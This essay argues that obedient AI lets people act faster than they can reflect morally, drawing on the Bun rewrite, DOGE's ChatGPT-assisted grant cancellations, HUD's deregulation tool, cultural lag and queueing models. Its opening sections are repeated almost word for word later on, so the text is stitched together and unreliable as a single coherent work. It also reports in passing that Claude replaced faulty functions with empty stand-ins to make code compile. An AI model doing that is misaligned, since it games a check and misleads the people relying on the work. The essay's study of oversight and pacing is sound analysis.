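# When AI lets people act faster than they can reflect morally

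## The argument and its forerunners

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want. Most of its literature deals with failure, such as systems that misread their instructions, deceive their developers or pursue aims of their own. But success could cause a different problem. If an AI reliably does what its users ask, they can build, decide and act much faster than before, while their moral thinking may not speed up. People would then make weighty and lasting choices before anyone had thought them through. Sociologists, lawyers and scholars of technology policy have described related gaps for about a century.

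The rewrite of one computer program gives an idea of how much AI can speed up work. Bun is a tool for running JavaScript code, with over 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Anthropic's AI model, Claude, translate all 535,496 lines of it from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that up to about 64 copies of Claude worked at once, some writing code and others looking for reasons to reject it. The job took 11 days and about $165,000 worth of computing at Anthropic's prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do it by hand. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and nobody did the translation by hand for comparison. But even if a year is three times too long, the AI still finished in about a tenth of the time.

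Without the AI, Sumner writes, the team would have kept fixing bugs one at a time, because it could not stop all other work for a year to do the rewrite. He began with a week's trial that he did not expect to work, and within a few days he had decided to adopt the result. So the AI's speed also created a decision that the team would otherwise not have faced. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, noticed that Sumner spent much longer promising a written account of the rewrite (9 May to 8 July) than the rewrite itself took.

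The choice of programming language for Bun had little moral significance. Sumner could also use a suite of tests with over a million checks to see whether the new program behaved like the old one, and moral questions have no such tests.

### Terms and premises

A principal is the person or organisation whose instructions an AI system carries out, here Sumner. An obedient AI reliably does what its principal asks and has no moral aims of its own, which is the goal of alignment in the narrow sense. Claude nearly met this definition, but when Sumner wanted every part of the program to compile, it began to replace faulty functions with empty stand-ins, and he had to change its instructions. Execution means carrying out a decision, such as by building, buying, writing, deploying or attacking. Moral reflection means working out what one ought to do or value, alone or with others, and includes hearing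 the people affected and revising one's view. A pace mismatch exists when important decisions arise and are carried out faster than those responsible can reflect on them.

In these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. AI greatly speeds up execution.
2. AI speeds up moral reflection less.
3. Some of the choices that people then make are weighty and hard to undo.
4. Choices that people make without reflection are worse on average.
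5. So obedience in an AI does not by itself secure a good outcome.

The argument depends on an unstated assumption that principals act about as soon as they can, whether because of rivals, deadlines or impatience. A faster tool does not force them to act sooner, and Sumner could have spent eleven days on the rewrite and eleven months thinking about it. If most principals would wait whenever the stakes are high, the argument does not support its conclusion, even though AI has sped up execution far more than reflection.

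Different kinds of evidence bear on the premises. Timings of work with and without AI test whether execution has sped up. The record of past moral change and trials of AI as an aid to deliberation bear on whether reflection speeds up less. Past attempts to reverse choices show how difficult they are to undo, and experiments that put people under time pressure test whether hurried choices are worse. Disobedient AI is a different problem. A system that deceives its principal or escapes from control calls for better alignment, but even perfect alignment would not weaken premises 1 to 4. It might strengthen them, since people will probably hand more work to a system they can trust.

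The published argument closest to this one is AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, a 2024 wiki page by Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something about as bad). They argue that AI may make events move very fast, that people need time to choose better than at random, that events could come to leave no room for human involvement, and that a future people don't steer will probably be bad for them. They compare this to a car, whose stopping distance includes the distance it travels while the driver reacts, so even perfect brakes don't help a driver who has had no time to press them.

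Grace and her co-authors are concerned with people losing control, whereas a principal with an obedient AI has full control but may still act without thinking. Two of the objections they list also apply to this argument. AI may make dangers arrive faster, but it may also help people notice and respond to them faster, which counts against premise 2. It is also unclear how much deliberate steering has contributed to the survival of civilisations. If it has contributed little, premise 4 could hold for single decisions but matter little for the course of history.

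### Obedient AI in government offices

Some cases in public administration have more at stake than Bun. In early 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body of the Trump administration, selected National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants for cancellation. The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs against the cuts, lists a spreadsheet by Justin Fox of DOGE among the court exhibits (ACLS, 2026). Fox had given ChatGPT the descriptions of 1,162 grants and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), with an answer of under 120 characters.

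In May 2026 Judge McMahon of the federal court in New York ruled the cancellations unconstitutional. The government had argued that ChatGPT, not its officials, had made the decisions. IBTimes UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants* reports that she rejected this argument and called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". She ordered the government to withdraw its termination letters but did not require it to pay the money immediately, according to Minnesota Lawyer's *Judge rules DOGE's cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* (2026).

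Nothing in this record suggests that ChatGPT disobeyed. The case is decent evidence for premise 3, since the cancellation took weeks, while the reversal took a lawsuit and about a year, and the money is still to come. It is weaker evidence that haste made the choice worse. According to SDNY Blog, a legal blog, the court found a glaring departure from the agency's usual review of grants, but it also found that the officials had classified the grants in an "expressly ideological" way. NEH staff had already flagged some grants as being at risk of promoting DEI, and Fox marked all of those as involving it. Officials with an ideological aim might well have cancelled the same grants after months of thought, so it is not obvious that the case supports premise 4, which is about choices that reflection would have changed.

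The US Department of Transportation's declared aim in using AI to write regulations is speed. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported in January 2026 that the department planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini model and get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. Complex rules take months and sometimes years. "We want good enough," its general counsel said, according to notes of a meeting. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals. The 30-day timeline was still a goal, but an unnamed member of staff said the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which was not yet published. *DOT Cuts Software Timelines From 18 Months to 18 Weeks Using AI* (Smith, 2026) reports that in July the department's deputy secretary made a narrower claim, that AI was speeding up rulemaking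 by processing the tens of thousands of public comments that complex rules attract.

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had an AI tool that proposed which rules to delete. In HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), a set of slides and instructions for staff, the tool's promoters say the work on one section of regulation takes 30 hours without AI and 1.2 hours with it. These figures are promotional and inconsistent, since the advertised saving is 93% but the hours given imply 96%. Staff used the tool to make decisions on 1,083 sections in under two weeks, according to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, which relays the *Washington Post*.

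HUD's staff officially make the final decision, but the instructions treat deletion as "the default case". Reviewers must write three or four sentences to justify keeping a rule that the tool would delete, but only one to justify deleting a rule that it would keep.

Reading and answering public comments had taken ten of the 30 hours, which the promoters would cut to twelve minutes. Comments let the people affected tell officials what they think, so under the definition above, handling them is closer to moral reflection than to execution. Software that groups a hundred thousand comments by argument may help officials take in more of what people say, or it may let them avoid considering it. Timesheets can't show which has happened, which makes premise 2 harder to measure.

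### Cultural lag

The oldest forerunner is the theory of cultural lag, which the American sociologist William Ogburn set out in *Social Change* (1922). He argued that the parts of a culture depend on one another but change at different rates. Material culture, which includes tools, machines and buildings, tends to change first. Adaptive culture, which includes the customs, laws and moral ideas that people use to manage material culture, changes later. The cultural lag is the delay between the two changes, during which material and adaptive culture fit each other badly.

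His best-known example is the industrial accident. Factory machinery injured more and more American workers in the later nineteenth century, but the common law required an injured worker to sue and prove the employer at fault, a rule that had made some sense in a small workshop. States began to pass workmen's compensation laws only around 1910, so the law lagged behind industry for decades.

According to Ogburn's later essay *Cultural Lag as Theory* (1957), someone who claims to have found a lag must name two variables, show that they once fitted each other, use dates to show that one changed earlier or more than the other, and show that they now fit less well. People who talk about lags usually supply only the dates.

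Critics have charged the theory with technological determinism, the view that technology develops by a logic of its own and society can only adapt. The standard counterexample is the bicycle, whose history Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker studied in the 1980s. Young men wanted a fast and daring machine, while women and older riders wanted a safe one, and these demands shaped the design that won. Ogburn replied that the part of culture that changes first need not be technology, although in modern times it mostly had been. A second objection, which I think is more serious for any talk of morals "catching up", is that calling something a "lag" assumes where the slower part ought to end up.

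## The argument and its forerunners

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what people want. Most of its literature deals with failure, such as systems that misread their instructions, deceive their developers or pursue aims of their own. A different worry arises if alignment succeeds. When an AI reliably does what its users ask, they can build, decide and act much faster than before, but their moral thinking may not speed up. People would then make weighty and lasting choices before anyone had thought them through. Sociologists, lawyers and students of technology policy have described related gaps for about a century.

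The rewrite of one computer program suggests how much faster AI can make people. Bun is a tool for running JavaScript code, with over 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Anthropic's AI model, Claude, translate all 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that up to about 64 copies of Claude worked at once, some writing code and others looking for reasons to reject it. The job took 11 days and about $165,000 worth of computing at Anthropic's prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do it by hand. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and nobody did the work by hand for comparison. But even if his estimate is three times too long, the AI still took only about a tenth of the calendar time.

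Sumner writes that without the AI, the team would have kept fixing bugs one at a time, because it could not stop all other work for a year to do the rewrite. He began with a week's trial that he did not expect to work, and within a few days he had decided to adopt the result. The AI's speed therefore also led the team to a decision it would not otherwise have faced. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, noticed that Sumner had been promising a written account of the rewrite from 9 May to 8 July, much longer than the rewrite itself took.

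The choice of programming language for Bun had little moral importance. Sumner could also check whether the new program behaved like the old one by running a suite of tests with over a million checks, whereas moral questions have no such tests.

### Terms and premises

A principal is the person or organisation whose instructions an AI system carries out, here Sumner. An obedient AI reliably does what its principal asks and has no moral aims of its own. Alignment in the narrow sense aims to produce such an AI. Claude was almost obedient in this sense, but when Sumner wanted every part of the program to compile, it began to replace faulty functions with empty stand-ins, and he had to change its instructions. Execution means carrying out a decision, for example by building, buying, writing, deploying or attacking. Moral reflection means working out, alone or with others, what one ought to do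 or value, and it includes hearing the people affected and revising one's view. A pace mismatch exists when weighty decisions arise, and people carry them out, faster than those responsible can reflect on them.

In these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. AI greatly speeds up execution.
2. AI speeds up moral reflection less.
3. Some of the choices that people then make are weighty and hard to undo.
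4. Choices that people make without reflection are worse on average.
5. So obedience in an AI does not by itself secure a good outcome.

The argument assumes, without saying so, that people act about as soon as they can, whether because of rivals, deadlines or impatience. A faster tool does not force them to act sooner, and Sumner could have spent eleven days on the rewrite and eleven months thinking about it. If most people would wait whenever the stakes are high, the conclusion loses its support, even if they can act much faster than they can reflect.

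Different kinds of evidence bear on the premises. Timings of work with and without AI test whether execution has sped up. The record of past moral change and trials of AI as an aid to deliberation test whether reflection speeds up less. Cases in which people tried to reverse their choices show how difficult that is, and experiments that put people under time pressure test whether hurried choices are worse. AI that deceives its principal or escapes from control is a separate problem, which calls for better alignment. Even perfect alignment would not weaken premises 1 to 4, and it might strengthen them, since people will probably hand more work to a system they can trust.

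The published argument most similar to this one is AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, a 2024 wiki page by Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart ("x-risk" means existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something about as bad). They argue that AI may make events move very fast, that people need time to choose any better than at random, that events could come to leave no room for human involvement, and that a future people do not steer will probably be bad for them. They give the example of a car, whose stopping distance includes how far it travels while the driver reacts, so even perfect brakes do not help a driver who has had no time to press them.

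Grace and her co-authors are concerned with people losing control, whereas a principal with an obedient AI has full control but may still act without thinking. Two of the objections they list also apply here. AI may help people notice and respond to dangers faster, as well as making the dangers arrive faster, which counts against premise 2. It is also unclear how much the survival of civilisations has ever depended on deliberate steering. If it has depended on it very little, premise 4 could hold for single decisions but matter little for the course of history.

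### Obedient AI in government offices

Some cases in public administration have more at stake than Bun. In early 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body of the Trump administration, chose National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants to cancel. The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs challenging the cuts, has published a list of the court exhibits (ACLS, 2026). One exhibit is a spreadsheet by Justin Fox of DOGE, who gave ChatGPT the descriptions of 1,162 grants and asked it to say in under 120 characters whether each one related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

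In May 2026 Judge McMahon of the federal court in New York ruled the grant cancellations unconstitutional. The government had argued that ChatGPT, not any official, had decided which grants to cut. IBTimes UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants* reports that she rejected this argument and called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". According to Minnesota Lawyer's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* (2026), she ordered the government to withdraw its termination letters but did not require it to pay the money immediately.

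Nothing in this record suggests that ChatGPT disobeyed. The case is decent evidence for premise 3, since the cancellations took weeks and the reversal took a lawsuit and about a year. It is weaker evidence that haste made the choice worse. The court found a glaring departure from the agency's usual review of grants, according to SDNY Blog, a legal blog, but it also found that the officials had classified the grants in an "expressly ideological" way. Where NEH staff had already flagged grants as at risk of promoting DEI, Fox marked them all as involving it. Officials with an ideological aim might well have cancelled the same grants after months of thought, so it is not obvious that this was a choice that reflection would have changed, as premise 4 requires.

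ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to speed up the writing of federal regulations by drafting them with Google's Gemini model. Complex rules take months and sometimes years, and the department wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough," its general counsel said, according to notes of a meeting. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals. *DOT Cuts Software Timelines From 18 Months to 18 Weeks Using AI* (Smith, 2026) reports a narrower claim by the deputy secretary in July that AI was speeding up rulemaking by helping staff digest the tens of thousands of public comments that complex rules attract.

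The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had an AI tool that proposes which rules to delete. HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), a set of slides and instructions for staff, puts the work on one section of regulation at 30 hours without AI and 1.2 hours with it. These figures are promotional and not very careful. The tool's promoters advertise a saving of 93%, but their own numbers give 96%. Staff used the tool to make decisions on 1,083 sections in under two weeks, according to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, which relays reporting by the *Washington Post*.

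On paper, HUD's staff have the final say, but the instructions treat deletion as "the default case". A reviewer has to write three or four sentences to keep a rule that the tool would delete, but only one to delete a rule that the tool would keep.

Ten of the 30 hours were spent reading and answering public comments, which the promoters would cut to twelve minutes. The people affected get a hearing through these comments, so on the definition above, reading and answering them is closer to moral reflection than to execution. Software that groups a hundred thousand comments by argument may help officials take in more of what people say, or may let them skip listening. Timesheets would look the same in either case, which makes premise 2 hard to measure.

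### Cultural lag

The oldest forerunner is the idea of cultural lag, which the American sociologist William Ogburn set out in *Social Change* (1922). He held that the parts of a culture depend on one another but change at different rates. Tools, machines and buildings, which he called material culture, tend to change first. The customs, laws and moral ideas that people use to manage them, which he called adaptive culture, change later. Cultural lag is the delay between the two changes, during which material and adaptive culture fit each other badly.

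His best-known example is industrial accidents. Factory machinery injured more and more American workers in the later nineteenth century. The common law still required an injured worker to sue and prove the employer at fault, a rule that had made some sense in a small workshop. States began to pass workmen's compensation laws only around 1910, decades after the rule had stopped fitting factory work.

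In the essay *Cultural Lag as Theory* (1957), Ogburn later set out what anyone claiming to have found a lag must do. They must name two things that vary, show that the two once fitted each other, show by dates that one changed earlier or more than the other, and show that they now fit less well. People who talk about lags usually supply only the dates.

Critics have charged Ogburn's theory with technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society can only adapt. A standard counterexample comes from Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker's work in the 1980s on the history of the bicycle. Young men wanted a fast, daring machine, women and older riders wanted a safe one, and these preferences shaped the design that won. Ogburn's answer to the charge was that technology need not be the part that changes first, although in modern times it mostly had been. The argument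 about AI is less open to this objection because it concerns principals who choose to act fast. A more serious objection to it is that the word "lag" assumes moral reflection should eventually accept the new practice, when it may end up rejecting it.

### The pacing problem

Lawyers and policy writers expressed the same idea as a claim about rates of change. Larry Downes argued in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009) that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert gave the gap its usual name, the pacing problem, in their 2011 edited volume, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. Marchant attributes the problem both to lawmakers writing rules for the technology of the time and to legislatures, agencies and courts becoming slower to act.

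The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses does not accept the picture of a race. She argued in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) that most existing law applies to new technology without trouble and that the hard cases fall into a few familiar types. The humanities grants case supports her view. Judge McMahon needed no statute on AI because the First Amendment already forbade what the officials had done with it.

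In their preprint *The Moral Check*, Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali (2026) extend the pacing problem from law to morals, arguing that moral judgement falls behind as well as oversight. They attribute part of the problem to engineering teams, which narrow their attention under competition to what they can measure. They propose a series of gates before training and release. At the last gate, reviewers compute a "Moral Check Index" with a pass mark of 80. A single breach of a critical safety condition sets the index to zero, so a developer cannot make up for it with good scores elsewhere.

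The diagnosis is close to premises 1 and 2, but the support for it is thin. Amin and colleagues assert that capability grows exponentially and judgement only linearly, and they illustrate the claim with a conceptual drawing. Their literature review is also inconsistent. They report 4,286 records from their database searches, but their table of those searches totals 589. They say in one place that they excluded 388 studies because of subject and publication type, and in another that they excluded them because of low quality scores.

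The European Union's AI Act is an example of a lag that can be dated. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. The makers of these systems must manage the risks, document the systems and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. An amending law moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

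| Date | Step in the AI Act | A leading model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission publishes its proposal | GPT-3 (2020) |
| December 2023 | Parliament and member states agree on a text | GPT-4 (March 2023) |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | GPT-4o (May 2024) |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for makers of general-purpose models | GPT-5 (August 2025) |
| July 2026 | The amending law postpones the high-risk duties | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) |
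| December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for uses such as hiring | |
| August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI inside regulated products | |

The high-risk duties will start more than six and a half years after the 2021 proposal, and the last will start more than seven years after. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers added them after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. GPT-3 could barely program, but Sumner did much of the Bun rewrite with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

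This meets only half of Ogburn's test. The dates show a delay, but they do not show that people are worse protected than they were, or that moral reflection caused the delay. The Commission's 2021 view of algorithmic hiring is broadly the one that became law, and much of the delay since then came from bargaining and unfinished technical standards. Other parts of the AI Act moved faster. Its outright bans, including the one on social scoring, applied from February 2025. The amending law that postponed the high-risk duties also bans AI-made intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, little more than four months after that law took effect. Few people needed time to decide that such material was wrong. Law can be slow even when the moral view is settled, so the AI Act's timetable is not a measure of premise 2.

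### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described a different difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it cheaply but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries, habits and other technologies have come to depend on it, and change has become slow and expensive. In one of his cases, lead in petrol, refiners and engine makers had both designed around the additive, so removing it meant changing fuels and engines together.

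Amin and colleagues cite Collingridge for the pacing problem, as many writers do, but his dilemma can arise without fast technology. A product that spreads over fifty years can become as hard to remove as one that spreads quickly, if its harms take sixty years to show.

The dilemma is famous and the remedy that Collingridge proposed for it much less so. He did not think that better forecasts were the way out. People who decide about new technology decide in ignorance, he argued, so they should prefer decisions they can correct: ones where a mistake comes to light early, where a response takes effect quickly and where being wrong costs little. In practice that means watching for errors after the decision, keeping alternatives alive, and being wary of very large projects with long building times. (Economists have a related notion, option value, for what it is worth to keep a choice open.)

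AI can make decisions easier to reverse, but it can also leave less time to correct them. Sumner writes that until very recently, the choice of a programming language was "a one-way decision" for a project like Bun. Now a team can revisit it in a fortnight. When a decision concerns code or text, faster execution also makes correction faster, so premise 3 covers fewer choices than it used to. Much of what people decide can't be corrected this way. A scholar who lost a fellowship in April 2025 does not get the year back when a court withdraws the letter. Faster execution may also shorten the early period in which Collingridge thought control was still easy. If a principal can go from an idea to wide use in weeks, others may have built on the result before the first evidence of harm appears.

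### What the AI version adds

In Ogburn's example, employers brought in the machines and legislators were slow to respond. Marchant describes a gap between laboratories and the agencies that oversee them. In both cases one party acts and another lags, so a natural answer is to strengthen the slower one, for example by giving the regulator more staff or quicker procedures.

In the AI version of the argument, people act faster than they can reflect on whether they should. Someone who gives an AI an order on Monday and has the result on Friday has had only those few days to consider whether it was a good thing to want. Up-to-date laws would not close this gap, since the law leaves most choices to the people who make them. A company, a ministry or an army can be in the same position, and so could a whole society in the thought experiment where a century of invention arrives within a decade.

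Existing methods for getting innovators to reflect offer limited help. Under the best-known framework of "responsible innovation", by Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten (2013), innovators should look ahead, involve the people affected, question their own purposes and change course when they learn something. Such methods "assume time to think", according to the ASU Future of Being Human initiative's *Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI in an Era of Accelerated AI Development* (2025), which an OpenAI model drafted and the initiative's director, Andrew Maynard, reviewed and edited. That text carries little authority as a source, but the framework does require time, because consulting people takes about as long as they take to answer.

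This problem may not be new. People have always been able to sign something, shoot someone or send a letter before thinking. Slow execution held back large undertakings, which took many people many months. In that time, somebody could object or the person in charge could have second thoughts. AI may now shorten these undertakings, but it is less clear how often that already happens. The Bun rewrite is a finished example, but hardly anyone would have had a moral objection to it. The Transportation Department's thirty-day rule was only a goal when ProPublica reported it.

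## How a gap between acting and reflecting opens

Slow execution used to leave people time for second thoughts, and they can lose that time when action speeds up more than reflection does. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined how faster computing affects people and their institutions in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018). He argues that nothing would change if everything sped up equally, because people notice speed only by comparing one process with another. When one process speeds up relative to another, either more of it happens for each unit of the other, or it happens before an event it used to follow. For example, a weapon may now come into use before the public debate about it rather than after.

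### A century in ten years

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought expect AI that does research to speed up technology enormously. To convey the pace, they imagine in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that the inventions, ideas and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 all happened in the ten years after 1925. In that decade, people walk on the Moon in mid-1929, and the Second World War lasts about seven months. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes of that to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Vasili Arkhipov, the Soviet officer who talked his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo, has less than an hour to do it.

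Taken literally, this scenario speeds everything up equally and should change nothing. If Kennedy also thinks ten times faster, he can think as much in 20 minutes as he ordinarily would in 200. The scenario is alarming because readers picture him thinking at his usual speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse see this and offer another picture, in which the century takes its full hundred years but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People then face the same inventions with a tenth of the time to read, argue and change their minds.

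They also quote Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, who took part in the negotiations over Cuba. He believed that the president and his advisers would have taken a quite different and riskier course if they had had to decide within twenty-four hours. This is plausible, since most of the advisers leaned towards an air strike on the first day. But it is one participant's view of one crisis, and the extra days helped partly because the two governments used them to exchange messages.

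Institutions follow procedures that take a fixed amount of time. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, must announce advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest this may be why its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine came almost a month after the trial results.

They think a century of progress within a decade is more likely than not. In their simplest model, that would take a 600-fold rise in total research effort over the ten years. Their conservative scenario has AI research effort growing ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort, which leaves a wide margin for experiments that nobody can speed up. However, they count growing computing power as a gain for AI researchers but not for human ones, who use it too. Their forecast could be much too high and the mechanism would still hold, because a gap opens whenever action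 speeds up more than reflection. They also don't claim that such rapid progress would be worse overall than progress at the usual rate.

Sandberg distinguishes two gaps. A "cybernetic gap" opens when a system changes faster than its controllers can track and correct it. An "ethical gap" opens when a system works too fast for people to keep setting the goals it pursues. With an obedient AI, the ethical gap is the main worry.

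As drones get faster, the pilot becomes the slowest part of the system, and Sandberg notes that the pilot takes the blame for slowness as well as for morally questionable actions. A nuclear missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, just about enough time for a telephone call, but only five between Islamabad and Delhi. Full authority to intervene is of little use to a general who has only five minutes, and *Who Can Say No?* (2026) treats the time to intervene as a separate condition of human control, alongside authority and outside oversight.

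### A queue of questions

Two small models make the mechanism easier to follow. Both are illustrations with invented numbers.

Suppose that L weighty questions arrive each year and that people can properly consider M a year. When L is larger than M, the share that gets proper consideration is at most M/L. If M is 10, people can consider every question when 8 arrive each year, but when 80 arrive, 70 go without proper consideration. Tripling M to 30, whether with AI advisers or more committees, would still leave 50.

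On these averages nothing goes wrong until L passes 10, so a society could speed up for some time without harm. In practice questions arrive irregularly and pile up sooner. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory to office work that needs human attention. In the notation used here, the average wait before anyone starts on a question is

W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × 1/M,

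where ρ = L/M is the share of capacity in use and c is the standard deviation of the time a question takes, divided by its average. With c = 1, a question waits nearly five months when 8 arrive each year, and almost two years when 9.5 do.

Many decisions can't be put off for two years, so someone makes them with less thought or none. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) models the same problem for patent offices, courts and academic journals, where AI lets people submit more than reviewers can read. An overloaded institution leaves some items unreviewed or gives each one less attention. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where a promotion can cut the hours an examiner gets for each application. After such promotions, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

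Naito also calculates that if the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the capacity postpones the overload by only 2.6 years, because the load doubles in that time. Tripling M, as above, would postpone it by a little over four years. Naito has not calibrated the model against any real institution, and the result depends on the load continuing to compound.

### A project with ten days of reflection

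Now take a project with 90 days of execution and 10 of reflection, and suppose that AI makes execution 100 times faster. (The Bun rewrite, on Sumner's estimate, went about 33 times faster, and measured gains on ordinary work are usually far smaller.)

| | Before | With execution 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | 90 days | 0.9 days |
| Reflection | 10 days | 10 days |
| Total | 100 days | 10.9 days |
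| Reflection as a share of the total | 10% | 92% |
| Total if reflection takes one day | 91 days | 1.9 days |
| Time saved by cutting reflection to one day | 9% | 83% |

Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science, says that the part of a job nobody can speed up limits how much faster the whole job can get. Even instant execution would make this project only ten times faster, and going any faster would mean spending less time on reflection.

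Cutting reflection saves nine days in either case, though, and if a day of delay matters no more than it did, the principal has no more reason to hurry than before. The pressure grows only if days become more valuable. Sandberg's reason to expect this is that faster work lets people do more in the same time. Nine days used to be enough for a tenth of another project, and now they are enough for nearly five projects of 1.9 days each. Competition adds to the pressure, because a rival who skimped on reflection used to finish in 91 days instead of 100, but now finishes in less than a fifth of the careful firm's time.

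Some of this pressure is visible at Anthropic, where AI now writes most of the code. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, some people there already feel human review is becoming a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change. Code review is not moral reflection, and the automated reviewer may add scrutiny rather than replace any. But review used to be a small part of the job, and it is now the obvious place to save time.

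The model understates the gap because it separates reflection from execution, whereas people often think about a thing while they are making it. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (2026) reviews arguments for slower software development and finds that most rest on the assumption that programmers write the code themselves, so that the hours spent writing are also hours for reflection. When an AI agent writes the code, those hours disappear. A team that used to do half its thinking while building would lose nearly all of that half without anyone deciding to cut it.

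### Do the questions really arrive faster?

Faster execution produces more actions, but not necessarily a larger number of weighty questions. The Bun rewrite raised hardly any. In some places, the number of items that need someone's judgement does seem to be growing. Naito reports that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Still, most patent applications are routine cases under existing rules.

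MacAskill and Moorhouse's list of "grand challenges" is closer to what the argument needs. It has nine named entries, including new weapons of mass destruction, claims to resources in space and the rights of digital beings, plus "unknown unknowns". The numbers in the queue model can't show whether the overload is real, because the model has no natural unit for counting questions. A society that can handle ten questions a year could easily handle nine in a decade, but each entry contains many smaller questions, and the rights of digital beings alone might take decades.

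People may still be protected even when AI changes faster than they can respond. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the time between consequential changes in deployed AI with the time people need to assess and respond to each one. If the first is shorter, there is a timing mismatch, but existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or developers may delay deployment until they have further controls. Whether the gap widens also depends on how large each change is and how much safety margin there was at the start.

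### One reflection for many cases

People also reuse their moral conclusions. A hospital that has settled its rules on consent doesn't debate them again for each patient, and the humanities grants case needed no new law. Sandberg describes societies as having layers that change at different speeds, with slow constitutions beneath faster laws, policies and fashions. He also mentions "cached" actions, which people plan in advance so they can start them quickly when there is no time for deep thought.

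This weakens the queue model considerably. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to human effort in AI-assisted work and treats the novel share of the work as the part that is hard to speed up. By the same reasoning, L should count only questions that are new in kind. If seven out of every eight questions are instances of something already settled, then only 10 of the 80 questions a year are new, and a capacity of 10 can handle them.

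Somebody must still notice when a case is new. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, which halt trading when the market moves in ways specified in advance. Sandberg warns that they let through anything else and can give a false sense of security. Moral rules can fail in the same way. Laws about death are written as if it were permanent, but MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that someone could restart a digital person from a saved copy, perhaps against that person's wishes. They suggest thinking through some questions ahead of time, such as how an AI should act when a president's order may conflict with the constitution. That moves reflection to a calmer period, but it helps only with situations that someone has foreseen.

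### Do human bottlenecks slow events down?

If execution has to wait for people, events move at human speed and no gap opens. Some economists expect such bottlenecks to restrain growth, and *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises the dispute. Philippe Aghion and colleagues, and later Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, argue that the tasks hardest to improve limit overall growth, however fast the rest become. But Davidson and colleagues have a model in which growth can still explode if automation spreads quickly enough. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies checking as the bottleneck, so even with 99% of execution automated, the last 1% of essential human oversight sets the pace.

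These models cover tasks that production can't do without, such as fitting a car with brakes. Moral reflection usually isn't one of them, because a product works just as well on launch day if nobody has thought about its morality. Reflection delays action only where a law, a custom or the principal's own conscience requires it.

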